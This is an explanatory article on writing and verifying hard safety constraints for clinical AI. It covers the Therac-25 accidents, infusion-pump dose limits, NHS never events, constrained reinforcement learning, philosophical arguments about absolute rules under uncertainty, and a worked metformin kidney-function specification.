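# Specifying and verifying inviolable safety constraints in clinical AI systems

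## What is a hard safety constraint in clinical AI?

A hard safety constraint is a rule that a system may not break, whatever the expected benefit. Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or encoded medical knowledge to help care for patients. The standard examples of its hard constraints are never recommending a contraindicated drug (one that the patient's allergies, illnesses or other medicines make too dangerous) and always alerting a human to signs of self-harm. Engineers were writing such rules into medical software by the early 1990s. Today, much of a system's behaviour comes from training on data, so people can no longer tell whether it will follow a rule by reading its code.

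### Four kinds of clinical AI

Risk prediction software uses patient data to estimate how likely a condition is. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two such products, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that score mammograms for signs of cancer. In the paper's scheme, a hospital sets a reliability target that divides the scores into three ranges. The software may set aside low-scoring cases and escalate high-scoring ones on its own, but a human must review cases in the gray zone between them.

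OaSiS was an early system for treatment or dose selection that researchers at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London were developing for chemotherapy clinics. *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (Hammond, Harris and colleagues, 1994) describes how it computed treatment suggestions from a clinical trial's written protocol and let the clinician amend them.

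Conversational systems talk directly to patients, as when a chatbot replies to someone who reports chest pain. Agents act on patient records. For example, an agent might read a discharge letter, update the medication list and queue a repeat prescription without a clinician reviewing each step.

A breach looks different in each of these settings. Checking a dose can be as simple as comparing a number with a limit. With a chatbot, someone first has to decide whether a reassuring paragraph amounted to telling the patient to stay at home. An agent can break a rule through a series of steps that are each harmless alone.

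### Conditions, prohibitions and obligations

A rule pairs a condition with an action. If the action is forbidden whenever the condition holds, the rule is a prohibition ("never give"). If the action is required, the rule is an obligation ("always escalate"). Written out a little more formally, with C for the condition:

```
Prohibition: whenever C is true of the patient,
             the output is not in the forbidden set F.
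Obligation:  whenever C becomes true at time t,
             action A happens no later than t + d.
```

Without the deadline d, nobody could ever show that a system had broken an obligation, because the system might still escalate later.

A system can satisfy every prohibition by doing nothing. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they tried a policy under which missing a cancer was unacceptable. For one of the mammography products, the best setting their method found ruled out no one and sent everything except the most certain positive results to a human. A system that does nothing fails every obligation, but obligations are harder to enforce. A checking program can inspect a proposed prescription and stop it, but when a system fails to escalate a sign of self-harm, there is no output to inspect, so the program has to detect the sign itself.

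In both cases the condition is tested against what the system has been told, which may be wrong or incomplete.

### Hard and soft constraints

Cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, can damage the kidneys. One of the rules that Hammond and colleagues drew up prohibits giving antibiotics that also harm the kidneys, such as gentamicin, during or immediately after cisplatin treatment.

A system could treat this rule as a soft constraint, weighing a penalty for breaking it against the expected benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system scores the expected benefit of gentamicin at 10 and that of a kidney-safe antibiotic at 7, and that the penalty is 2. The system chooses gentamicin, 8 to 7. Raising the penalty to 5 reverses the choice for this patient, but the system chooses gentamicin again for the next patient if its expected benefit is 13 and the alternative's is still 7. Under a hard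 constraint, the system removes gentamicin from the list before comparing the options, however large its expected benefit.

Let B(a) be the expected benefit of action a, let v(a) be 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and let λ be the penalty for a breach. The soft version picks the action with the highest B(a) − λ·v(a). The hard version picks the action with the highest B(a) among those for which v(a) = 0. The two agree in every case only if λ is larger than any difference in benefit that could arise and at least one permitted action is always available. That is a lot to assume when the benefits are estimates from a trained model. If no action is permitted, the hard version has nothing to pick, and the system needs a fallback, such as handing the decision to a clinician.

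A rule can have exceptions and still be hard. The general form of the gentamicin rule, for example, applies only if the harmful drug has an alternative without the same harmful effect. When such an alternative exists, the rule must be followed without weighing it against other considerations.

### Written, enforced, shown to hold

When people say that a clinical system "has a rule" against something, they may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

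The weakest claim is that the rule is written down, perhaps as a sentence in a hospital policy or in a chatbot's instructions. Such a sentence is rarely a specification, which states a rule exactly, including its inputs, units, time limits, exceptions and treatment of missing data. The phrase "immediately after cisplatin" is clear enough for an oncologist, but a program needs a number of hours or days, a list of the antibiotics that count, and an instruction for patients whose records give no date for the last infusion.

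A stronger claim is that the rule is enforced, meaning that something can stop a bad proposal before it reaches the patient. In most current designs, the proposal comes from a learned model, the part of the system trained on data. Developers can train that model to respect the rule, which may make breaches rarer but not impossible. They can also add an enforcement layer, which is software outside the learned model that checks each proposed output and can block or change it. This layer cannot stop an output that reaches the patient by another route, or account for facts it has no access to.

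For a patient, the most important claim about a safety rule is that it has been shown to hold. Proof or testing can support that claim, and a single counterexample, a concrete patient case or sequence of events in which the system breaks the rule, is enough to refute it. Testers usually report a violation rate, the share of cases in which the system breaks a stated rule. A measured rate of zero is encouraging but limited evidence. At the strictest setting, Kim and colleagues' method placed 290 of about 1,000 cases in one mammography product's rule-out range, and none of the 290 had cancer. But the method chooses its cutoff so that no cancer in the available data falls below it, so the result is weaker evidence about new patients.

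Even counting violations takes judgement when a system works in language. Reading thousands of conversations is slow, so testers often use a language-model judge, a language model used to classify whether an output or a set of rules breaks a requirement. The reported violation rate then reflects the judge's errors as well as those of the system under test.

Any combination of these claims can be true while the rest are false. A system may go through a long trial without breaking a rule that nothing enforces. Another may perfectly enforce a badly written specification. Most of these combinations occurred in medical technology well before it used machine learning.

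### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, causing deaths and serious injuries. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had protective circuits that monitored the beam independently of the computer, and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented operation in an unsafe state. For the new machine, AECL relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. Preventing an overdose therefore depended heavily on the same software that set up the treatment and turned on the beam. That software ran several tasks at once on shared memory without proper synchronisation, so the outcome could depend on the order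 in which the tasks ran. Leveson and Turner found that these timing faults played an important part in the accidents.

AECL did have an argument that the Therac-25 was safe. Its March 1983 safety analysis excluded residual software errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure. In February 1986, the company wrote to a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. Less than a month later, there was another overdose, in Tyler, Texas.

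The older Therac-20 contained the same software error implicated in the Tyler deaths, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences and nobody was hurt. The 1987 corrections to the Therac-25 included a circuit that Leveson and Turner describe as essentially a hardware interlock. It detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. This circuit is an enforcement layer in the sense used above, and it works regardless of why the software commanded too much radiation.

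Safety checks need correct requirements as well as independent hardware. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming an accident on a single cause, and they consider the Therac-25 fairly unusual in having involved coding errors at all. In their account, most computer-related accidents came from faulty requirements, such as omissions and conditions that the designers had not handled properly. An independent check built to the same requirements would not have prevented those accidents.

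### Safety rules in medical expert systems

The rules for OaSiS came from a British project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions), which the cognitive scientist John Fox set up in the early 1990s to work out how to design AI for safety-critical settings. The computer scientist Subrata Das worked on the project and co-wrote the 1994 paper on OaSiS.

Their team read many cancer-trial protocols, talked to clinical and pharmacy staff, and tried to generalize the safety reasoning they found. Under the rule behind the gentamicin example, action 1 should not accompany action 2 if five conditions hold: action 2 is a necessary part of the plan, action 2 produces some effect, the effect is potentially hazardous, action 1 makes the effect worse or more likely, and action 1 has an alternative that does not. Combined with pharmacological facts, this template yields many specific prohibitions. Another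 template yields obligations, such as giving fluids beforehand to counter dehydration from vomiting.

When a doctor changed the recommended treatment, OaSiS checked the change against the prohibitions before accepting it into the plan. The first implementation used a simple logic that Hammond and colleagues found too limited, because it could not express the order of events in time or distinguish between safe, authorised and obligatory actions. They were experimenting with a richer logic that had a separate operator for each of these ideas. They could translate statements about time, safety and authorisation into ordinary first-order logic, where standard automated reasoning works, but they could not generally do this for statements about obligation, so requirements were harder to formalise than prohibitions.

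Fox and Das published the wider programme as a book, *Safe and Sound*, in 2000. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Fox and Thomson (2003) proposed four levels of risk for advisory software. The most serious level, for example, included recommending a contraindicated drug. For some applications they suggested "guardian" functions that watch how the system is used and intervene when a decision looks inappropriate or a hazard has not been addressed. They cautioned that automated checks can find contradictions and gaps in a medical knowledge base, but nobody can prove in principle that the knowledge is clinically complete or objectively correct, and software working exactly as intended can still give bad advice.

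Industry adopted little of this. In the interview *John Fox on AI safety*, Fox told Luke Muehlhauser that companies building commercial tools from AI research had concentrated on winning and keeping customers, and that active safety management had not caught on as much as he wanted.

### Dose limits in infusion pumps

Hospitals did adopt a simpler kind of rule on a large scale. A "smart" infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein at a programmed rate, holds a drug library, a list of medicines with limits on dose and rate. By 2013, 72.9 percent of US hospitals used such pumps, up from 44 percent in 2007, according to *Infusion Pumps* (2020) from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. When a nurse enters a dose outside the expected range, a soft stop gives a warning that the nurse can override without changing the settings. A hard stop prevents the infusion until someone reprograms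 the pump. (Software for ordering drugs also has hard stops, which the prescriber cannot dismiss on screen.) The FDA's *Infusion Pump Risk Reduction Strategies* advises hospital pharmacists to consider hard limits for high-risk medications.

With smart pumps, the rule is both written and enforced, but the effect on patients is still uncertain. AHRQ describes the evidence on medication errors as mixed. In an Australian before-and-after study by Wiseman and colleagues, administration errors fell from 8.1 to 3.9 percent after smart pumps were introduced, though this design cannot rule out other causes. Another study that AHRQ cites found one or more discrepancies in 67 percent of infusions despite the pumps.

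Part of the explanation is that a limit applies only to infusions that are checked against it. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reports in its *Sentinel Event Alert 63* that bypassing the pump or its library accounted for about 10 percent of infusion errors and policy violations in a 2016 study. The limit also covers only what the library contains, so a dose can be within the range for a drug that the patient should not receive at all.

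### Never events

Medicine sometimes uses the word "never" for outcomes. In 2002 the National Quality Forum in the United States selected 27 serious incidents, including surgery on the wrong body part, and called them never events. England's National Health Service (NHS) followed in 2009 with a list of eight, which it described as "largely preventable". In 2015 the NHS changed the wording to "wholly preventable", reasoning that national guidance already provided strong systemic protective barriers. The standard example of such a barrier is a connector shaped so that a syringe will not fit the wrong line.

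Hospitals continued to report these events. NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* (2026) gives a provisional count of 403 reported incidents between April 2025 and March 2026 that appeared to meet the definition. Of these, 166 were wrong-site surgery and 121 were objects left inside patients. In 15 cases, staff gave an oral medicine into a vein, the kind of error the special connector is meant to rule out.

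England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) had already looked into why in 2021, when it analysed ten of its own investigations, covering seven types of event that made up more than 96 percent of the never events recorded in 2018/19. The barriers it found were neither strong nor systemic, so HSIB's *Never events* concludes that these incidents were not wholly preventable and did not fit the official definition. In the terms used above, the health service had written its rules down and assumed they would be enforced. HSIB recommended removing such events from the list and looking for barriers that would work.

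NHS England's *Never Events framework* reports that 66 percent of the 854 people and organisations that answered a 2024 consultation considered the framework unfit for purpose, while 8 percent thought it effective. The preferred replacement, announced in September 2025, would no longer require every listed incident to be wholly preventable.

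## What does "never" mean when the facts about the patient are uncertain?

The rule "never give penicillin to an allergic patient" could apply to patients with a recorded allergy, patients whose estimated probability of an allergy reaches a set threshold, or patients who are actually allergic. Suppose a man is allergic to penicillin and reacted badly to it as a child, but his record lists "no known allergies". A learned model estimates a 4 percent chance of an allergy from an old letter that mentions a rash after an antibiotic. If the system prescribes penicillin, it follows the rule based on records but breaks the rule based on actual allergies. It also breaks the rule based on estimated probability if the threshold is 4 percent or lower.

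Software can directly guarantee only the version about the record. The enforcement layer reads a stored value and removes the drug if it is "allergic". It could also compare the 4 percent with a limit, but that protects the man only if the estimate is good, and retraining the model may change the estimate. No program can look up the true allergy, so any guarantee about it also needs a claim about how well records or estimates match patients. Many recorded penicillin allergies turn out to be wrong.

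Philosophers make a similar distinction between what a person objectively ought to do, given the facts, and what they subjectively ought to do, given what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* introduces it with a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, and Jill cannot tell which is which. The natural answer is that she should give drug A, although she knows it is not the best of the three. Read objectively, the rule "Never give a drug that will kill the patient" forbids only the lethal drug, which Jill cannot identify. To guide her, the rule has to refer to her evidence, and it then forbids both B and C.

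### Four formal readings

Reinforcement learning trains a system to make a series of decisions by rewarding good results. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares ways of writing safety rules for such systems as mathematics. Let R be the total benefit of a patient's course of treatment and N the number of times the system breaks a given safety rule during it. E is the average over all possible courses, and P is probability. "Never" then has at least four readings.

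| Reading | What the system does | Can it break the rule for an individual patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximises E[R] − λ·E[N] | Yes, if the expected benefit exceeds the expected penalty |
| Limit on expected cost | Maximises E[R] while keeping E[N] ≤ ξ | Yes, if the average stays within ξ |
| Chance constraint | Maximises E[R] while keeping P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ | Yes, in up to a share δ of courses |
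| Every possible course | Maximises E[R] while keeping N = 0 on every course | No, provided the model of the patient is right |

Uncertainty weakens the rule under the penalty reading. If the penalty for giving penicillin to an allergic patient is 100 and the chance of an allergy is 4 percent, the expected penalty is 4, so the system will prescribe penicillin when the expected gain is 5.

The limit on expected cost comes from the constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the patient's next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The constrained version adds a cost with an upper limit. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to the cost having the same mathematical form as the reward. An algorithm can therefore subtract the cost from the objective as a penalty weighted by λ, and adjust λ until the average cost meets the limit. The standard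 form also gives less weight to later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a breach at step 100 counts about 37% as much as one at the start, which is hard to defend if the breach is a fatal dose.

An average also doesn't show how breaches are distributed across patients. Suppose System A breaks the rule once each for 10 patients in every 1,000, while System B breaks it 10 times for one patient in every 1,000. Both average 0.01 breaches per patient, so a penalty or a cost limit treats them alike. But the probability that a given patient suffers any breach is 0.01 under System A and 0.001 under System B. A chance constraint with δ = 0.005 therefore rejects A and accepts B, even though B repeatedly harms one patient in every 1,000.

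Chance constraints over a whole course are difficult to solve directly, so researchers often replace them with a stricter limit on expected cost. This works because N is at least 1 whenever there is a breach, so P(N ≥ 1) cannot exceed E[N]. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on robots, sets the cost of each unsafe step at 1 − δ/(T+1) and of each safe step at −δ/(T+1), where the course has T+1 steps. The deductions total δ over the course, so the total cost is N − δ, and keeping its average at or below zero keeps the probability of a breach at or below δ. This guarantee holds exactly without discounting. With discounting, the probability can exceed δ by a margin that shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1. A system can meet the chance constraint without meeting the stricter limit. System B, for example, meets a chance constraint of 0.001, but its expected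 number of breaches is 0.01.

Only the last reading matches the ordinary sense of "never". Researchers usually require the constraint to hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, and Wachi and colleagues list medical treatment among the uses that motivate the step-by-step form of this requirement. *Saute RL* (2022) trains for it by adding a running record of the remaining safety budget to the system's state and making the cost infinite once the budget is gone. Any policy whose expected cost stays finite then satisfies the constraint almost surely. In practice the method uses a large finite number in place of infinity. The paper says that this is often a good approximation but can fail in some settings, which is the same problem with large penalties noted earlier.

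Even a perfect solution guarantees the constraint only for the courses of events that the model includes. If the model treats the patient's record as correct, the guarantee doesn't cover an allergy missing from the record. But if the model gives every patient a tiny chance of an unrecorded allergy, prescribing penicillin to anyone could breach the constraint, so the system can never prescribe it.

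### Jackson and Smith's argument against absolute rules

An absolutist moral theory forbids some kinds of act whatever the consequences, so its prohibitions are hard constraints in the sense used here. Jackson and Smith (2006) argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that such theories have no good way to handle cases where someone is unsure whether an act is of a forbidden kind.

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, restates their main example. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. Suppose it is right to kill someone who is deliberately attacking others but absolutely forbidden to kill someone who threatens them innocently. You do not know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. How likely must it be that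 a skier is innocent before shooting that skier is forbidden?

If any chance that an act is of the forbidden kind is enough to rule it out, the theory forbids almost everything, since almost any act carries some such chance. This is the penicillin problem again, and the mammography software had a milder form of it, clearing nobody when missing a cancer was unacceptable. If the rule applies only when people are certain, it almost never applies. The remaining option is a threshold, t, somewhere in between. You may not shoot if the probability of innocence is above t, but you may if it is below t and enough lives are at stake.

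The objection to the threshold is that small risks add up. Suppose a clinical system has a threshold of 0.001 and makes two independent prescribing decisions, each with a 0.0008 chance of giving a drug to someone for whom it is forbidden. The threshold allows each decision on its own, but the chance that at least one breaks the rule is 1 − 0.9992², or about 0.0016, so the threshold seems to forbid making both. After 1,000 such decisions, the chance of at least one breach is about 55 percent.

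Jackson and Smith also suppose that you could hit both skiers with a single bullet. That would be one act with a risk above t, so the theory would forbid it but permit the same deaths with two bullets. Similarly, if the two drugs arrive as one bundled order, the ordering software calculates a combined risk of 0.0016 and blocks it, but a clinician who enters them separately gets both.

The threshold's position is also hard to justify. Tarsney asks why a 0.27 chance of breaking a promise should be nothing to worry about when a 0.28 chance is strictly forbidden, and notes that Jackson and Smith (2016) make the same objection in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*.

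### Replies to the argument

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold by asking who could object to the act. If a constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to, the risks to different people need not be added together. If two patients each face a risk of 0.0008, neither can object under a threshold of 0.001, and nobody faces the combined risk of 0.0016. This fits medicine fairly well, since clinicians already think about risk one patient at a time.

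Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, finds two weaknesses in a view of this kind. The paradox returns when both risks fall on the same person, as they would if one patient needed both drugs. The view can also permit a massacre while forbidding a small gamble. In his example, the threshold is 10 percent, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer. The rule forbids the shooting but permits destroying the city, because no resident faces more than a 10 percent risk. Similarly, a medical rule with a threshold of 0.001 would permit a software update that is certain to kill one randomly chosen patient out of 2,000, but forbid a drug with a 0.0011 chance of killing one patient.

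Another reply applies the threshold to whole sequences of acts. The chance constraint in the table does this within one course of treatment. If δ is 0.001, a system that has already used 0.0008 has only about 0.0002 left. Huemer objects that courts will almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials, even if they convict only when the chance of innocence is far below the threshold. A limit on the whole sequence would therefore require shutting the courts down. A hospital with one risk allowance for all its patients could use it up by noon and then have to refuse treatments it had given that morning.

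Tarsney accepts a threshold and tries to derive it from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. In his model, keeping an absolute duty has infinite value and breaking one has infinite negative value. When the safe option is otherwise worse and everything else is certain, it dominates if the other option has at least a 0.5 chance of breaking the duty. Uncertainty about the other benefits can lower this threshold, to 0.4 in one of his examples.

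A clinical system that tolerated a 49 percent chance of a fatal reaction would be absurd, and Tarsney himself says that thresholds of this size look implausible for serious constraints. He offers the figure as a minimum that other principles can make stricter. He replies to the accumulation problem by saying that each choice should be evaluated separately, even when one movement carries out two of them. He admits the awkward result that the theory forbids a shot that hits both skiers if it is the only shot available, but permits the same shot if the shooter could also have hit them one at a time.

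Patrick Hawley defended another version of the threshold view in The Journal of Philosophy (2008). Lee-Stronach concedes part of the criticism in *Morality, Uncertainty*. He proves that a rule which judges an act by its own risk alone cannot do all four of the following: give a verdict on every act, forbid some acts that are merely risky, permit others, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. But he argues that an absolutist can meet these demands with other kinds of rule, such as one that compares the available options and forbids any that does not minimise a particular kind of wrong.

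Jackson and Smith's argument applies to rules about estimated risks but not to hard rules about stored facts, because a field in the record either contains a penicillin allergy or does not. However, a rule about stored facts may not match the patient. Developers who limit estimated risk should at least state whether a limit of 0.001 applies to each order, each patient or each year, since the level of protection is very different in each case.

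### Ranking rules strictly above benefit

A designer might try to avoid thresholds by ranking safety above benefit. The system compares two options on safety first and considers benefit only if they tie, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letter of two words only if the first letters match. Philosophers call this lexical priority. It differs from a hard constraint when every option breaks a rule, because the system can still pick the option that breaks it least.

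When the facts are certain, options often tie on safety and benefit settles most choices, but such ties almost disappear under uncertainty. Suppose one antibiotic has a two-in-a-million chance of causing a forbidden reaction and cures 95 percent of patients, while another has a one-in-a-million chance and cures 60 percent. A strict ranking selects the second drug, and would still select it if it cured only 5 percent. The designer can tell the system to treat all risks below some level as equal, but that means choosing a threshold again.

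Giving a breach infinite negative value does not help either. Tarsney points out that an option with a tiny chance of a breach then has the same expected value as one certain to cause a breach. If every option also has some chance of fulfilling an infinitely valuable duty, the expected values are undefined. Huemer's solution gives the rule a large but finite weight W and multiplies it by the probability p that the rule applies. This removes the paradoxes but turns the hard constraint into a soft one.

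### When two absolute rules conflict

Two prohibitions cannot conflict as long as some action violates neither. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who defended absolute prohibitions, observed that being forbidden to lie does not settle what to do instead. *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) quotes her list of alternatives, including telling the truth, changing the subject and saying nothing. Software can nearly always say nothing, so a conflict usually involves an obligation.

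A chatbot might have two absolute rules. It must always alert a human to signs of self-harm, and it must never disclose what a patient says without consent. If a patient describes a plan to end their life and refuses consent, the chatbot can't follow both rules. Handing the case to a clinician would still break the second rule, because the handover is itself a disclosure.

The designers could write an exception into the confidentiality rule, letting the chatbot tell the on-call clinician about signs of self-harm. Like the gentamicin rule, the confidentiality rule would still be hard despite its exception. But designers can write exceptions only for conflicts they have foreseen. A fixed ranking of the rules also covers unforeseen conflicts, though crudely. If the self-harm rule always outranks the confidentiality rule, the chatbot will override the patient's privacy just as completely for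 an ambiguous joke it classifies as a sign of self-harm as for a written plan.

### Missing facts and the harm of withholding treatment

Patient records are often incomplete, so a rule must specify how to handle missing facts. A fail-closed system assumes the more dangerous value, so it treats a patient with no allergy entry as allergic. A fail-open system assumes the safer value and goes ahead.

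Failing closed strengthens the guarantee about the record. Penicillin goes only to patients for whom someone has recorded that they have no allergy, and a lost file or broken data feed cannot disable the rule unnoticed. For this to work, the record must distinguish "asked, none known" from "never asked", which a simple tick box cannot do because an empty box could mean either.

The argument against it is that the patient may need the blocked treatment. When the circuit added to the Therac-25 halts the beam, the patient can usually wait for another session, but a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may die while the system waits for an allergy history. Withholding treatment is therefore a clinical decision with its own risks, and it is a safe fallback only if the patient can safely wait or has a good alternative. One trial tested a near-total block on a drug combination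 that included warfarin, and researchers ended it early because the block had delayed treatment that patients needed.

The better default can depend on how much harm it would do to withhold the drug. Let p be the chance that a patient with a blank record is allergic, H the harm of giving the drug to someone who is, and W the harm of withholding it from someone who is not. Failing closed does less expected harm when p·H is greater than (1 − p)·W. With invented values of p = 0.02 and H = 100, p·H is 2. For a mild infection with a good alternative drug, W might be 1, which makes (1 − p)·W equal to 0.98, so failing closed does less expected harm. For sepsis with no alternative at hand, W might be 10, which raises (1 − p)·W to 9.8, so giving the drug does less expected harm. The rule can still be hard, because people weigh these harms once, when they choose the default, and the system does not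 repeat the calculation for each patient.

Sometimes a missing fact has more than one dangerous value. Both very high and very low blood potassium, for example, can stop the heart. Suppose a system must never give potassium to a patient whose level is high and must always give it to one whose level is dangerously low. If the level is unknown and both rules fail closed, the system must assume that the level is high for one rule and low for the other, so it is both forbidden and required to give potassium. The sensible response is to measure the level. A specification can require this by pairing a temporary block on giving potassium with an obligation to obtain the missing fact within a set time and to call a clinician if that time runs out.

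Failing closed has different drawbacks when it means alerting someone. If a chatbot is unsure whether a message is a sign of self-harm, an alert takes up staff time and may intrude on the patient, but it does not withhold care. If the same chatbot treated every unstated fact as dangerous before answering a question about medicines, it would have to assume that anyone who did not mention their kidneys, allergies or a possible pregnancy had a problem with all of them, and it could discuss few medicines.

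## Who decides which rules are absolute, and how are they made precise?

Absolute rules for clinical AI come from developers, clinicians, guideline committees, regulators and legislators, and several of them often help define a single rule. For example, a drug regulator might set a kidney-function limit, while a hospital's clinicians decide how recent the blood test must be and a programmer decides what happens when there is no test.

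### From a hazard to a rule

Safety engineers usually begin with the harm and work backwards. Suppose a hospital wants a pump that automatically adjusts insulin for patients in intensive care. The harm to prevent is brain damage from very low blood sugar. The hazard, or potential source of that harm, is insulin flowing into a patient whose blood sugar is already low or falling.

The engineers then look for commands that could cause this. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, developed by Nancy Leveson, co-author of the Therac-25 study. Analysts consider four ways each command can be unsafe: the system gives it when it should not, fails to give it when it should, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. For the command "deliver insulin", the pump might start when blood sugar is low, act on a reading two hours old, or keep going after the level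 has begun to drop. Failing to deliver insulin causes a different harm, very high blood sugar, and needs its own rule. Researchers have defined hazards in a similar way for the AI Clinician, a system that recommends sepsis treatment.

Each unsafe command becomes a requirement. A first draft with illustrative numbers might read, "The pump shall not deliver insulin if the latest blood sugar reading is below 4.0 mmol/L or more than 60 minutes old."

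The next step is validation, which means checking that this is the right requirement. (Checking that the pump meets it is verification.) An intensive-care nurse might point out that many of these patients are fed through a tube. If someone stops the feed for a scan and the insulin continues, blood sugar can fall dangerously before the next reading, even if the pump follows the draft rule perfectly. The designers would have to add a rule about interrupted feeding and a way for the pump to detect that the feed has stopped.

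The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* describes this kind of consultation for an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care. It suggests using interviews or simulations to find out what clinicians need, then getting their feedback on a prototype. The resulting requirements include a manual override, training that keeps up clinical skills, and alerts that let staff follow what the AI is doing without overloading them. Each of these still has to be turned into a specification. For instance, nobody can test whether a pump avoids alert overload until someone sets a maximum number of alerts per shift. The guidance also cautions that consultation is not enough by itself, because clinicians may not foresee how a machine they have never used will fail.

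Most requirements from a hazard analysis should not become hard constraints. A hard constraint makes sense when the harm is severe, the software can check the condition from the data available to it, and clinicians cannot think of a patient who would need the forbidden action. If they can think of one, the rule needs an exception or should be a soft constraint.

### A full specification for metformin

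Metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, but in patients with poor kidney function it can increase the risk of lactic acidosis, a potentially deadly build-up of acid in the blood. The current US limits come from an FDA safety communication (2016) and use the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a blood-test estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30 mL/minute/1.73 m². The FDA does not recommend starting it between 30 and 45. If a patient already takes it and their eGFR falls below 45, the clinician should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing.

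Only the limit of 30 is a hard constraint. A programmer who coded "not recommended" as a block would make the rule stricter than the FDA's.

The rule "Never give metformin if the eGFR is below 30" needs more detail before it can be programmed, starting with which products count. The FDA lists 21 brand names for products that contain metformin, and 16 of those products combine it with another drug. A program that searches product names for the word "metformin" would miss Janumet, so the check has to use active ingredients.

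Units can also cause errors. The "1.73 m²" means the figure is adjusted to a standard body size. Records may also hold creatinine clearance, an older estimate in plain mL/min that can differ from the eGFR for the same patient. If the software calculates the eGFR itself, it starts from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. US laboratories report creatinine in mg/dL and many others in µmol/L, and 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L. If the software misread a dangerously high 3 mg/dL as 3 µmol/L, the patient's kidney function would appear excellent and the software would allow metformin. A check for implausible values would catch this error.

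The specification must also state which equation is used to calculate eGFR. The 2009 equation gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same creatinine. In 2021, US kidney specialists recommended replacing it with one that ignores race. A 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL has an eGFR of about 31 under the 2009 equation and about 29 under the new one. If the limit is 30, the new equation moves him from permitted to forbidden, although his kidneys have not changed. Rounding can also move a patient across the limit, since a laboratory may print 29.6 as 30.

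The FDA calls for an eGFR before treatment starts and at least once a year afterwards. It advises testing more often in patients at higher risk of kidney problems, such as the elderly, but gives no interval, so clinicians have to choose one.

Even a recent eGFR result can mislead if the patient has since become acutely ill. The eGFR equation assumes that creatinine is steady. When kidneys fail suddenly, creatinine can take a day or more to rise, and until then the result overstates kidney function. Contrast dye for a scan is another risk, and it needs a separate rule with its own timer. The FDA says that certain patients, including those with an eGFR between 30 and 60, should stop metformin at or before the scan and restart only if a test 48 hours after the scan shows stable kidney function.

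If there is no blood test result, what the rule should do depends on whether the patient already takes metformin. Someone who has never had it can usually wait for a test, so the rule can fail closed. But a patient who takes it every day may run out while the system waits, so a clinician has to review the request before that happens.

Put together, and again with some illustrative numbers, the specification might look like this:

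```
Scope:       any new order or renewal of a product whose active
             ingredients include metformin
Input:       latest eGFR in mL/min/1.73 m², 2021 equation, unrounded,
             with the date of the blood sample
Block if:    the latest eGFR is below 30, however old the sample
Hold if:     there is no eGFR, or
             the sample is over 12 months old (6 months if the
             patient is over 75), or
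             the record shows an acute illness since the sample
             -> request a blood test; a clinician reviews the order
                within 2 working days
Refer if:    the eGFR is at least 30 but below 45, or
             the patient is under 18
             -> a clinician weighs benefits and risks
Priority:    block, then hold, then refer
Otherwise:   this rule permits the order
Exceptions:  none that the software may apply
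```

An old result counts only if it is bad. If old bad results were ignored, a patient whose eGFR was 25 fourteen months ago would move from "block" to "hold" just because nobody had repeated the test.

| Proposed order | Facts on record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin renewal | eGFR 29.6 last month, printed as 30 | Block |
| New order for Janumet | No eGFR | Hold |
| Metformin renewal | eGFR 62, fourteen months ago | Hold |
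| Metformin renewal | eGFR 62 last week, severe vomiting since | Hold |
| New order for metformin | eGFR 38 last week | Refer |

The fourth result depends on someone having recorded the vomiting where the software can read it.

### Absolute rules that changed

For about twenty years after metformin's approval in 1995, its US label had a different limit. It warned against using the drug in patients with kidney disease, which it defined partly by creatinine. The cut-off was 1.5 mg/dL for men and 1.4 for women, according to Patient Care. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2021) equate this roughly with an eGFR below 60.

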